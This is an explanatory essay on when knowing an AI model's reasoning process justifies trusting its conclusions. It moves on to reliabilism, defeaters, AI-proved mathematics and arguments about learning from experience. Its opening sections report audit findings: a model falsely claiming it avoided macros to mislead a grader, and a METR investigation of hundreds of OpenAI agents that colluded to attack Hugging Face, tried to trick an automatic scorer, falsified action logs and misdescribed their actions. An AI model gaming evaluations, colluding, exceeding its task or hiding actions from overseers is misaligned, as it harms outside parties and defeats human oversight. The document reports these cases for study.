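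These comparisons provide some of the controls that a single case lacks. They are good evidence that the method detects something related to tests, though it could still be wrong about any one transcript. They do not show that the suspicion caused the refusal, since a model might suspect a test and decline to blackmail Kyle for other reasons.

The evidence was weaker in a case from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Auditors told the model to write a program without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to the program saying it hadn't. The autoencoder described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, but the model's own text contained no such reasoning. The false line is enough to show that something had gone wrong, but the claim that the model had a grader in mind depends on the descriptions.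 That claim is more credible because, in a related experiment, editing a description of a reward changed Opus 4.6's answers.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is one run of a model that works on a task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to obtain a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, although an outsider might guess that they were looking for solutions to steal.

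METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a shared message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

The agents' circumstances are the first evidence about their motive. The benchmark's creators estimate that between 30% and 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and many agents had concluded that theirs was one of them. A stolen solution would have been no use to such an agent. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had also found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained the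 flag in the intended way. They still needed a way past this check, and they hoped that records on Hugging Face would contain clues about how it worked.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. The attack makes sense only if the agents falsely believed that the check existed. The evidence that they believed this goes beyond what they wrote. They warned newcomers not to look at their flags, because a flag in the transcript would count against them, and they spent days looking for ways to make their transcripts misleading. They relied on the same proposition in one task after another, as the definition of belief used here requires.

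METR also had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and label every motive those 100 agents expressed for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting the scorer's source code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts, in private datasets | 89 |
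| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or dividing up the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts barely support METR's conclusion, since almost as many agents mentioned solutions or records as mentioned the scorer. The difference was larger when an analysis agent chose one main motive for each transcript. It judged that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR thinks the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want the records to learn about scoring.

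The agents' actions before the attack are better evidence, because some of them took risks to learn about the scorer, which is harder than writing that they cared about it. For most of the two days before the attack, most activity on the board went into ways to trick or tamper with the evaluation. Some agents near the end of their budgets risked failing their own tasks to send the others information about the scorer, with nothing to gain for themselves.

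One of the main organisers also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might host the programs the agents were supposed to exploit. It sent other agents to check, and when they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. If it had wanted only stolen solutions, it would have had no reason to stop. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, and METR could not tell whether it had decided to stop or had run out of budget.

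### How confident METR was

METR calls its answers preliminary and says only that the attack "seemed" to have this main motive. It did not have time to check the labels behind the table carefully. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR found that the agents reading the transcripts made errors, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It could not rule out that they had lied.

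This bias doesn't clearly favour one motive over the other, because wanting to trick a scorer is hardly more flattering than wanting to steal answers. But it may have made the agents look more purposeful than they were. METR reports that they often didn't clearly know how the attack would help them and joined it hoping to find something interesting. Choosing one main motive for each agent could hide this. The human investigators made mistakes too, and until their third visit they thought that "PHASEONE", part of an agent's name, was a stage in a project.

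The records were also less reliable than those of an ordinary experiment, because in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had made the log show a different action or result from the real one. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, apparently acting as if the scorer would not read them. The chains of thought are therefore less likely to have been falsified than the record of actions.

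The agents' reasoning also helped METR interpret the false logs. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning about altering transcripts was always about fooling the automatic scorer, though someone who saw only the logs might assume they were hiding from people. However, the agents also gave misleading descriptions of some of what they did on Hugging Face, and METR considers these the strongest examples of hiding from humans.

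None of this shows that the written reasons produced the decisions. Some of the reasons were unflattering. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A model writing to please a reader would probably not have put it that way. But the experiments with planted hints show that a chain of thought can mention one influence and omit another. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why so many joined in. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

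Researchers could test METR's explanation directly by telling one group of agents that the scorer checks only the flag, telling another that it also reads transcripts, and seeing which group looks for information about the scorer. If the explanation is right, the first group should submit their flags without looking. Nobody could run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and withdrawn it from research. The nearest substitute would be to test GPT-5.6 Sol in a sealed environment, though the model might behave differently with fewer agents or with no real company within reach.

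The agents' situation, actions and reasoning therefore all support METR's conclusion about the motive. The conclusion is more convincing as an account of what most of the agents were trying to do than as an explanation of any one agent's decision. The actions alone would have supported it much less well. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise argues that reading a model's chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this model's chain of thought is less useful for such monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the evidence that GPT-6 Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so.

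## Whether knowing the process justifies the conclusion

Suppose researchers have tested the model on altered versions of the engineer's footbridge files, traced its calculation and intervened on the steps they found. All the evidence shows that the model added up the loads, compared the total with the strength of the girders, and answered "safe" because the girders were stronger. The engineer now knows how the model reached its conclusion, but does that give her a good reason to believe that the bridge is safe?

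### An argument from process to conclusion

Someone who thinks it does could argue from four premises.

1. Interpretation can identify the process that produced this particular answer.
2. The engineer can tell that processes of this kind usually give true answers to questions like hers.
3. The information that went into the process was true.
4. If such a process produced an answer from true information, anyone who knows this is justified in believing the answer, unless they have other evidence against it.

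If all four are true, she is justified in believing that the bridge is safe.

Researchers can sometimes identify the process, but only in outline, and more than one explanation may fit the same network. However, the engineer mainly needs to know whether the verdict depended on the loads or the title page, not every step behind it. Tests on files where the title page doesn't match the loads can often show which.

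Interpretation helps least with checking whether the model's information is true. A perfect trace might show that the model read a strength of 40 tonnes from a drawing, but someone would still have to test the steel to find out whether the supplier delivered that grade. False information from training is just as hard to detect through interpretation, because a model can reason correctly from a planted falsehood.

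The hardest premise to defend is that she can recognise a good process. She might know from engineering that a designer should compare loads with strength, or she might count how often models that do this are right. In both cases her knowledge comes from outside the interpretation. A tidy attribution graph doesn't show that the process is good, because the graph of a model that judged bridges by their colour could look just as tidy.

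People can often recognise a sound method without having time to carry it out. The head of a laboratory, for example, may approve a procedure and never repeat the 3,000 measurements. Interpretation could help the engineer in the same way by showing that the model followed a method she approves of, so that she would have to trust it only to have carried out the steps correctly. She wouldn't need the model if she had checked the figures and could do the comparison herself, and learning what it did wouldn't help if she knew too little engineering to judge the method.

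Whether the last premise is true depends on what justification requires.

### Having good reasons and believing for them

A person can have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. Suppose a sailor reads a barometer that indicates a storm but expects one only because of his horoscope. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the *basing relation*. Most would say that the sailor has a justification for expecting a storm, but his belief is not justified because he doesn't base it on the barometer. On most accounts, basing is at least partly causal, so the barometer reading would have to help produce or sustain his belief for the belief to be based on it.

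The footbridge model is like the sailor if it writes three true reasons about girders, frequency and foundations but answers "safe" because of the title page. The experiments that compare a model's stated reasons with the causes of its answer therefore test something close to the basing relation.

The engineer's belief may still be justified when the model's is not, because she can check the three reasons and base her own belief on them even if the model ignored them. A model can also use a good method and misdescribe it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. Anyone who relied on its answer was right. An unfaithful explanation is a reason to stop trusting what the model writes about itself, but it doesn't show that the reasons are bad or that the answer is wrong.

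### How an idea arises and what supports it

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a claim, from the context of justification, in which people assess its support. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede uses this distinction to argue that scientists can often learn from a neural network they do not understand.

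One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with its algebraic ones, but they didn't know how. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably a connection to find. They then calculated which measurements affected the network's error most, and three stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the *natural slope*, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. After finding knots that broke their first version, they proved a revised one:

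|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³.

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, c is a constant, and vol and inj are two more geometric measurements, volume and injectivity radius. The formula limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope. The proof doesn't use the network, so the theorem would still be true if the network's accuracy had been a fluke.

In Duede's other example, about earthquakes, no proof was available. A network scored 0.85 at predicting where aftershocks would occur, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant. Duede argues that a theory using them has to be justified by its own accuracy and its fit with the rest of physics,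 and that nobody needs to know whether the network represents these quantities.

Duede thinks opacity becomes a problem when people treat a network's output as a finding in its own right. The engineer would do this if she accepted "safe" without redoing the calculation. He writes that in high-stakes settings such as medical diagnosis, a decision maker who can't explain why a model recommended one decision over another may reasonably doubt that the decision is justified. He cites the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who argues that scientists and the public need transparency, partly because it helps them detect artifacts, results that come from the instrument rather than the thing it measures. This is a good reason to look inside the footbridge model. If an artifact affects only cases outside the test, a high test score can't reveal it, but a trace that leads back to the title page might.

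Duede accepts that past accuracy gives some support to a network's outputs, but says this support usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require. Philosophers who emphasise reliability think outputs can be justified without transparency.

### Relying on a process nobody can follow

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the kind of process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman proposed the best-known version in 1979, and Durán and Formanek restate the view in *Grounds for trust* (2018). On this view, a person does not have to understand the process or even know that it is reliable. For example, people gained knowledge by sight long before anyone knew how the retina worked.

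Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations, which may take more steps than any person could check. Their *computational reliabilism* looks for support outside the calculation, from four sources:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks its results against measurements.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers see whether models built in different ways give the same result.
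- *A history of successes and failures.* Methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that have failed.
- *Expert knowledge.* This is the weakest of the four, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek also say that a researcher who thinks a checking method is reliable must have reasons for thinking so, which Goldman's theory does not require. Those reasons need reliable sources too, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

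Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He insists that a reliable system must tend to give true outputs over a suitable range of cases, including ones it hasn't met, so a good track record isn't enough. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure for which guessing gives 0.5. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested that it hadn't just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its outputs, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang had no grounds for inferring it from facial traits.

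Durán concludes that looking inside the network could not have helped, because it would be circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it. This goes too far, because the engineer who learns that her model compared loads with girders already knows from engineering, not from the model, that this is a good method. Durán's own verdict on the face classifier also depends on a very general fact about its process, which is that its only input was images of faces. Nobody had to look inside the network to discover that.

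A system can also be reliable in one setting but not in another. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' judgements. Similarly, a language model's score on physics exams may be a poor guide to how reliable its conclusions about bridges are.

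This raises a well-known difficulty for reliabilism, the *generality problem*. Any answer comes from a process that belongs to many kinds. The verdict on the footbridge is an answer by a language model, an answer about engineering, and perhaps an approval prompted by a title page. These kinds may have very different success rates, and the theory doesn't specify which one counts. Interpretation can help by showing that an answer belongs to a narrower, more informative kind. But narrower kinds have fewer past cases from which to estimate a success rate.

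### Accurate explanations of accurate models

Scientists who use a model often want to know how something in the world works, not only what will happen, and they may hope to learn this by explaining an accurate model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference from the model to the world fails, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model works the way the world does.

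DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Explanations of the networks' outputs showed that they relied partly on the edges of the image and on the small markers that label a patient's left or right side. The explanations were faithful, since moving a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than moving a random patch of the same size. But the markers were useful only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The explanations displayed the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of lung, so researchers needed to know about medicine and the source of the images to tell which was a sign of disease.

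More testing would not always expose such a feature. Suppose a network diagnoses patients by how they are positioned for the X-ray, and sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones in every hospital that anyone can test. A network that relied on the lungs would make the same predictions, so test scores could not distinguish the two networks. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but the tests include no such patient. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and both require knowledge about the disease or the hospitals.

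Oh and Jin's last case is a model that agrees with the world on every possible input. Another model could also agree on every input but work differently inside, like the two programs that print 5050. A scientist might read a faithful explanation of the model that happens to share the world's structure, and so form a true belief about the world. But she would have had the same evidence if she had been given the other model, so her belief is true by luck.

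Oh and Jin accept that reliability can justify believing a model's prediction, but they deny that reliability and faithfulness together can justify a claim about mechanism. The engineer could therefore be justified in believing a reliable model's prediction that the bridge is safe. If she also wants to know why such bridges stay up, an explanation of the model gives her only a possibility to investigate.

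That may still be valuable. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), an earlier paper by one of the same authors, defends explanations that researchers produce by applying a separate method to an opaque model after training. Critics object that these explanations only approximate what the model does. Oh replies that scientists regularly learn from simplified models, and that an approximate explanation can advance knowledge if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests.

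His example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreas tissue. Researchers usually focus on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied more on two other kinds of cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells, so Klein and colleagues measured the distance from fat cells to the clusters of hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that this distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, which supported the claim suggested by the explanations.

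In both papers, an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs evidence from elsewhere. Oh's defence is also limited to models that predict a known kind of outcome. It excludes generative models, so it doesn't automatically cover a chatbot's account of a bridge.

### Why bad news about a process counts for more

A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Evidence about how a model reached a conclusion often acts as a defeater, and less often establishes the conclusion.

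A model answers multiple-choice questions with four options, and the questions contain hints that each point to an option at random. When the model works an answer out, it is right 90% of the time. When it follows the hint, it is right 25% of the time. It follows the hint in 20% of its answers, so its overall reliability is

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77.

A user who knows only this should be 77% confident in any one answer. She then reads the model's explanation, which doesn't mention a hint. Suppose the model mentions the hint in a quarter of the answers that a hint determines, about the rate Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in none of its other answers. Suppose also that it is equally likely to mention a hint whether the hint is right or wrong.

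Out of 100 answers, the model works out 80 and gets 72 of them right. It takes the other 20 from hints and discloses this in 5. That leaves 15 undisclosed hint-driven answers, of which 3.75 are right on average. The user is therefore looking at one of 95 answers without a disclosure, and the chance that it is right is

(72 + 3.75) / 95 ≈ 0.797.

The model's silence has raised her confidence from 77% to about 80%. Silence would tell her more if the model disclosed hints more often.

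| Share of hint-driven answers that disclose the hint | Confidence in an answer that mentions no hint |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 75% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% |

If researchers could tell her the true process, her confidence would either rise from 77% to 90% or fall to 25%. The 13-point rise is four times as likely as the 52-point fall, so the expected change is zero, as it must be if 77% was the right starting point.

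The imbalance depends on how much she trusted the model to begin with. If the model followed hints in 80% of its answers, its overall reliability would be 38%. Learning that it had worked out an answer would then add 52 points, and learning that it had followed a hint would subtract 13. For models that are usually right, learning that an answer came from a bad process changes the estimate more than learning that it came from a good one, and people are most likely to rely on those models.

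Process evidence is also more useful for undermining conclusions than for supporting them, for reasons that don't depend on these numbers. One bad step can be enough to undermine an answer, whereas showing that a process was good requires checking the input and every step that matters, including steps that current methods cannot read. Also, the user could reach 90% confidence only because someone had already marked many worked-out answers. Without that record, or some other reason to trust the method, she would not know how confident to be, even if she knew the model had worked the answer out.

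Philosophers call a defeater *undercutting* if it removes support for a conclusion without being evidence that the conclusion is false. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so learning about the hint puts the user back where she would have been without the model. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a crack in one of the girders. If the engineer learns that "safe" came from the title page, she loses a reason to think the bridge is safe without gaining one to think it is dangerous. She can replace the lost reason by doing the calculation.

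### A proof that a computer has checked

How much the process matters depends on what else supports the conclusion. It matters least for a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. In the programming language Lean, for example, a model can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can verify every step. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the model guessed or copied the proof. The reader still has to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means.

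On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, while the rest had only a written proof. By contrast, OpenAI had helped to formalise the proofs in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August.

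According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further papers used, and that OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, but only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs without a Lean check to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

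For those results, the model's reliability still matters, at least until a mathematician has checked the argument. Once she has followed the written proof and found it sound, she has her own reasons to believe the theorem, and the model's record no longer matters to her. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help people judge its record, since a list of successes doesn't show how often it fails.

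A formal check can also support a theorem without supporting the written proof published with it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, readers can believe the theorem, but they cannot use the Lean check as evidence that the written proof is correct.

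The same article describes a result for which outsiders have neither kind of proof. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. The company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until they release it, everyone else has only OpenAI's word and the model's record. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that even a successful Lean check cannot establish that a result is new or important.

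### Chess ideas that people can use

Interpreting a chess AI can help people learn from its moves as well as decide whether to trust them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. A grandmaster who saw it recommend a strange sacrifice would already have good reason to think the move was strong. But he might not know why, and then he couldn't use the idea behind it in his own games.

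In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and showed four top grandmasters positions that exemplified them. All four got better at solving such positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

A grandmaster who has learned such a concept can look for it on the board, work out the moves that follow and judge whether they help. In terms of the basing relation, his belief that a move is good then rests at least partly on reasons in the position that he can assess himself, and not only on AlphaZero having chosen it.

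The result is modest because only four players took part, and solving positions that illustrate a concept is easier than recognising when it applies in a game. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules are completely known and anyone who doubts an idea can play it out. That makes Oh and Jin's worry about mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about the world easier to address in chess than in medicine. A concept from a medical model might be just as easy to teach and still be about the markers on the X-ray rather than the disease.

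### A forecast nobody can check yet

Suppose the engineer next asks whether the bridge will still be safe in 2080 without major repairs, and the model says yes. She can't prove this or check the outcome, and no language model is old enough to have a track record of fifty-year forecasts. Apart from her own judgement, most of what she has to go on is how the model reached its answer.

The model might have copied the figure from a brochure by the company that makes the steel, in which case the forecast is no more reliable than the brochure. Or it might have used the salt in the air and the thickness of the paint to estimate how fast the steel would rust, then compared the loss with the spare strength of the girders. This is a much better basis for the forecast, but it doesn't establish that the forecast is true. For example, the calculation may assume that the town will repaint the bridge every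 fifteen years. If the engineer knows this, she knows the forecast might fail if the town doesn't repaint, and she can ask whether the town has budgeted for it.

The model might instead have relied on something that has worked in every past case but is about to stop working, like the positioning of patients in Oh and Jin's example. Perhaps a certain builder's bridges have always lasted because that builder worked only for rich cities, which could afford the upkeep. In the existing records, the builder's name would predict a bridge's survival just as well as good maintenance does, so no test on past bridges would show which the model used. An intervention on the model might show this, but the engineer would still need to know that maintenance is what preserves a bridge and that this town is poor.

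She could also ask several models, which would be a simple form of the robustness analysis that Durán and Formanek describe. They mention a comparison between two simulations of the spread of flu, one representing individual people in Italy and the other representing whole populations linked by travel. Agreement between such different models is some evidence that the result doesn't come from a quirk of either one. Language models often learn from much the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Evidence about how they reached their answers could show how independent they are. The engineer would have more reason to believe the forecast if three models reached 2080 by different calculations from different data, but their agreement would add no support if all three took the figure from the same brochure.

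## Reasoning from data and reasoning from life experience

An older colleague might tell the engineer not to ask a language model about bridges at all, because it has never stood on one. Even an attribution graph showing that the model had compared every load with every girder wouldn't satisfy him, because the model would still have learned about both from other people's writing.

His objection can be put as a short argument.

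1. A model's conclusions come from records that other people made.
2. People can know some matters only by living through them.
3. So a model's conclusions about those matters are second-hand at best, and perhaps unjustified.

A belief can be second-hand and still be justified. The engineer learned most of what she knows about the chemistry of steel from other people, and nobody thinks she is wrong to rely on it.

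The second premise is also ambiguous. It may mean that *somebody* has to live through a thing before anyone can know about it. Nobody would know that pedestrians dislike a swaying deck if no pedestrian had ever stood on one, but once a few have complained, others can learn this from a report. Or it may mean that *each person* has to live through a thing to know about it, which is perhaps true of what the swaying feels like. Only this stronger reading implies that a model can't get the knowledge from records.

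### Three senses of experience

"Experience" can mean *sensing*, as when the engineer feels the deck move under her feet. It can mean *learning from the results of one's own actions*, as when she specifies a light deck, pedestrians complain, and she makes the next one stiffer. It can also mean *having a life with something at stake*. Her career could end if the bridge fell, and her children cross it on the way to school.

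A tourist who crosses a swaying bridge once feels the sway but learns nothing about design. AlphaZero learned chess from the results of its own moves, but no livelihood depended on its games. Many current models accept photographs and sound recordings, and engineers could connect one to motion sensors on the bridge. Developers also train models on the results of the models' own attempts at tasks. It is much harder to give a model a life in which things could matter to it. A chatbot does not go hungry, grow old or lose friends, and whether anything could matter to it depends partly on whether it is conscious, which nobody has settled.

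So the colleague needs to say which kind of experience he means. If he means only that the model has never felt a deck move, sensors might partly answer his objection.

### Learning from reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton defines experience as what an agent senses and does in its ordinary interaction with the world. By this definition, Sutton notes in *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, supervised learning involves no experience because it uses specially prepared training data. Pretraining is similar, since the model predicts passages that people wrote and its predictions don't affect what it reads next. The first premise is therefore accurate for pretraining.

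It is less accurate for models that developers also train by reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that AI agents will come to learn mainly from their own experience. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. AlphaProof first learned from around 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then from 100 million more that it generated by interacting with a formal proof system.

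What a model can learn this way depends on where the reward comes from. Silver and Sutton contrast human *prejudgement*, in which an expert decides whether an answer looks good, with *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, while someone who bakes the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward. If raters reward the footbridge model for reports that look sound, it learns what they believe about bridges, but if a town built its designs and rewarded it according to how much the bridges swayed, it could learn something that none of the raters knew.

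The cake example also shows that data and experience overlap. The word "tasty" is a record made by another person, but it is also a result of the model's own action. Silver and Sutton similarly note in a footnote that dogs learn entirely from experience, but that people are part of that experience.

Their paper is mostly a forecast, and Silver now runs a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that is trying to make it come true. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is building a system that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. If it worked, the first premise would be false of that system. But they are describing a plan, and they work for Sequoia, which is investing in the company.

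The appeal to reward is also weakest on the subjects where the colleague's second premise is most plausible. A computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, but it can't check whether a description of grief is right. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn which advice helps from users' reports of how bad their headaches are. The assistant would learn about the effects of its advice, but everything it knew about the pain itself would still come from the people who felt it.

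Silver and Sutton partly agree with the colleague. They argue that a model trained to imitate people inherits their mistakes. A model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits. People gave up such ideas by running experiments, and an agent that can't test its assumptions against the world will only repeat what people already believe.

### Laws inferred from text

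Pietsch argues in *Nothing New Under the Sun* that models infer general laws from text by *variational induction*, which means changing the circumstances and seeing whether the outcome changes too. The argument is against a stronger form of the first premise, that a model only rearranges the records it has read.

For example, the training text may contain many sentences like "The steel beam rusted in the salt air." Replacing "steel" with "oak" makes "rusted" unlikely, while replacing "beam" with "bolt" leaves it likely. The verb therefore depends on the material rather than the shape. A model that has learned this can complete a sentence about a steel weathervane even if no one has written that sentence before. Experimenters reason in the same way when they change one condition and hold the others fixed.

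Pietsch's account fits Ruis and colleagues' evidence that models combine procedures from many documents, and it is a good answer to the charge that models just copy. But the laws he describes connect words with other words, so they apply to steel only as far as people's writing about steel is accurate. A model in pretraining also can't choose what to vary. An engineer who wonders whether the paint prevents the rust can leave a beam unpainted, while the model can learn the answer only if somebody has written about an unpainted beam.

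The first premise is therefore false if it means that models copy their conclusions, though it is true of much of what chatbots write if it means that other people gathered the evidence. Historians also rely on evidence that other people gathered, and few people would dismiss a book about the Roman army because its author had no firsthand experience of it.

### Mary, the vampires and the octopus

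The best-known case for the second premise comes from Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out. He later changed his mind, and philosophers still disagree about what Mary gains. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought she gains abilities, such as being able to imagine and recognise red, but learns no new fact.

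How much Mary knew before she left matters more for language models. She could already have said which tomatoes people call red and which colours they tend to confuse. Her story supports the strong reading of the second premise, but only for knowledge of what an experience is like. That includes how the sway will feel to pedestrians, but not whether they will complain about it or the answer to the engineer's question about safety.

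L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) applies a similar idea to decisions. Someone with the chance to become a vampire can't know beforehand what it would be like. Vampires may all say they love it, but becoming one might have changed what they care about. Paul argues that having a first child resembles this, so a woman can't rationally decide by imagining how her life as a mother would feel. Critics reply that she can use what other parents report. Paul worries that she would then no longer be choosing from her own point of view.

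According to Paul, this woman can't know in advance what motherhood would be like for her. An adviser with more life experience can't tell her either, whether she asks a friend with three children or a chatbot that has never raised a child but says she will be glad she had one.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a broader claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning the words without anything they refer to, cannot learn what the words mean. In their story, two castaways on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to impersonate one of the castaways. Its replies are convincing until the other castaway meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

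A current chatbot would have plenty of suggestions, because its training text includes a lot of writing about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. The story is therefore a poor guide to what a system trained on most of the internet can say. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot may produce good advice without connecting the word "bear" to any animal. Their argument is also about text alone, so it doesn't directly cover models that learn from pictures or from running programs.

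Some evidence suggests that text contains more of the world's structure than the story implies. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites work by Patel and Pavlick in which text-only models could extend spatial directions such as "left" and "right" to new cases. Studying people who lack one of the senses is another way to find out how much language can convey.

### What blind adults know about animals

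John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but think that "yellow" was a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. They then compared how often each group put a given pair of animals in the same pile.

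They also scored how easily sighted people could put each feature into words. The score is high if people use few words and agree on them.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about animals' colour, even though colour is the easiest feature to describe. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings, but not what colour they are.

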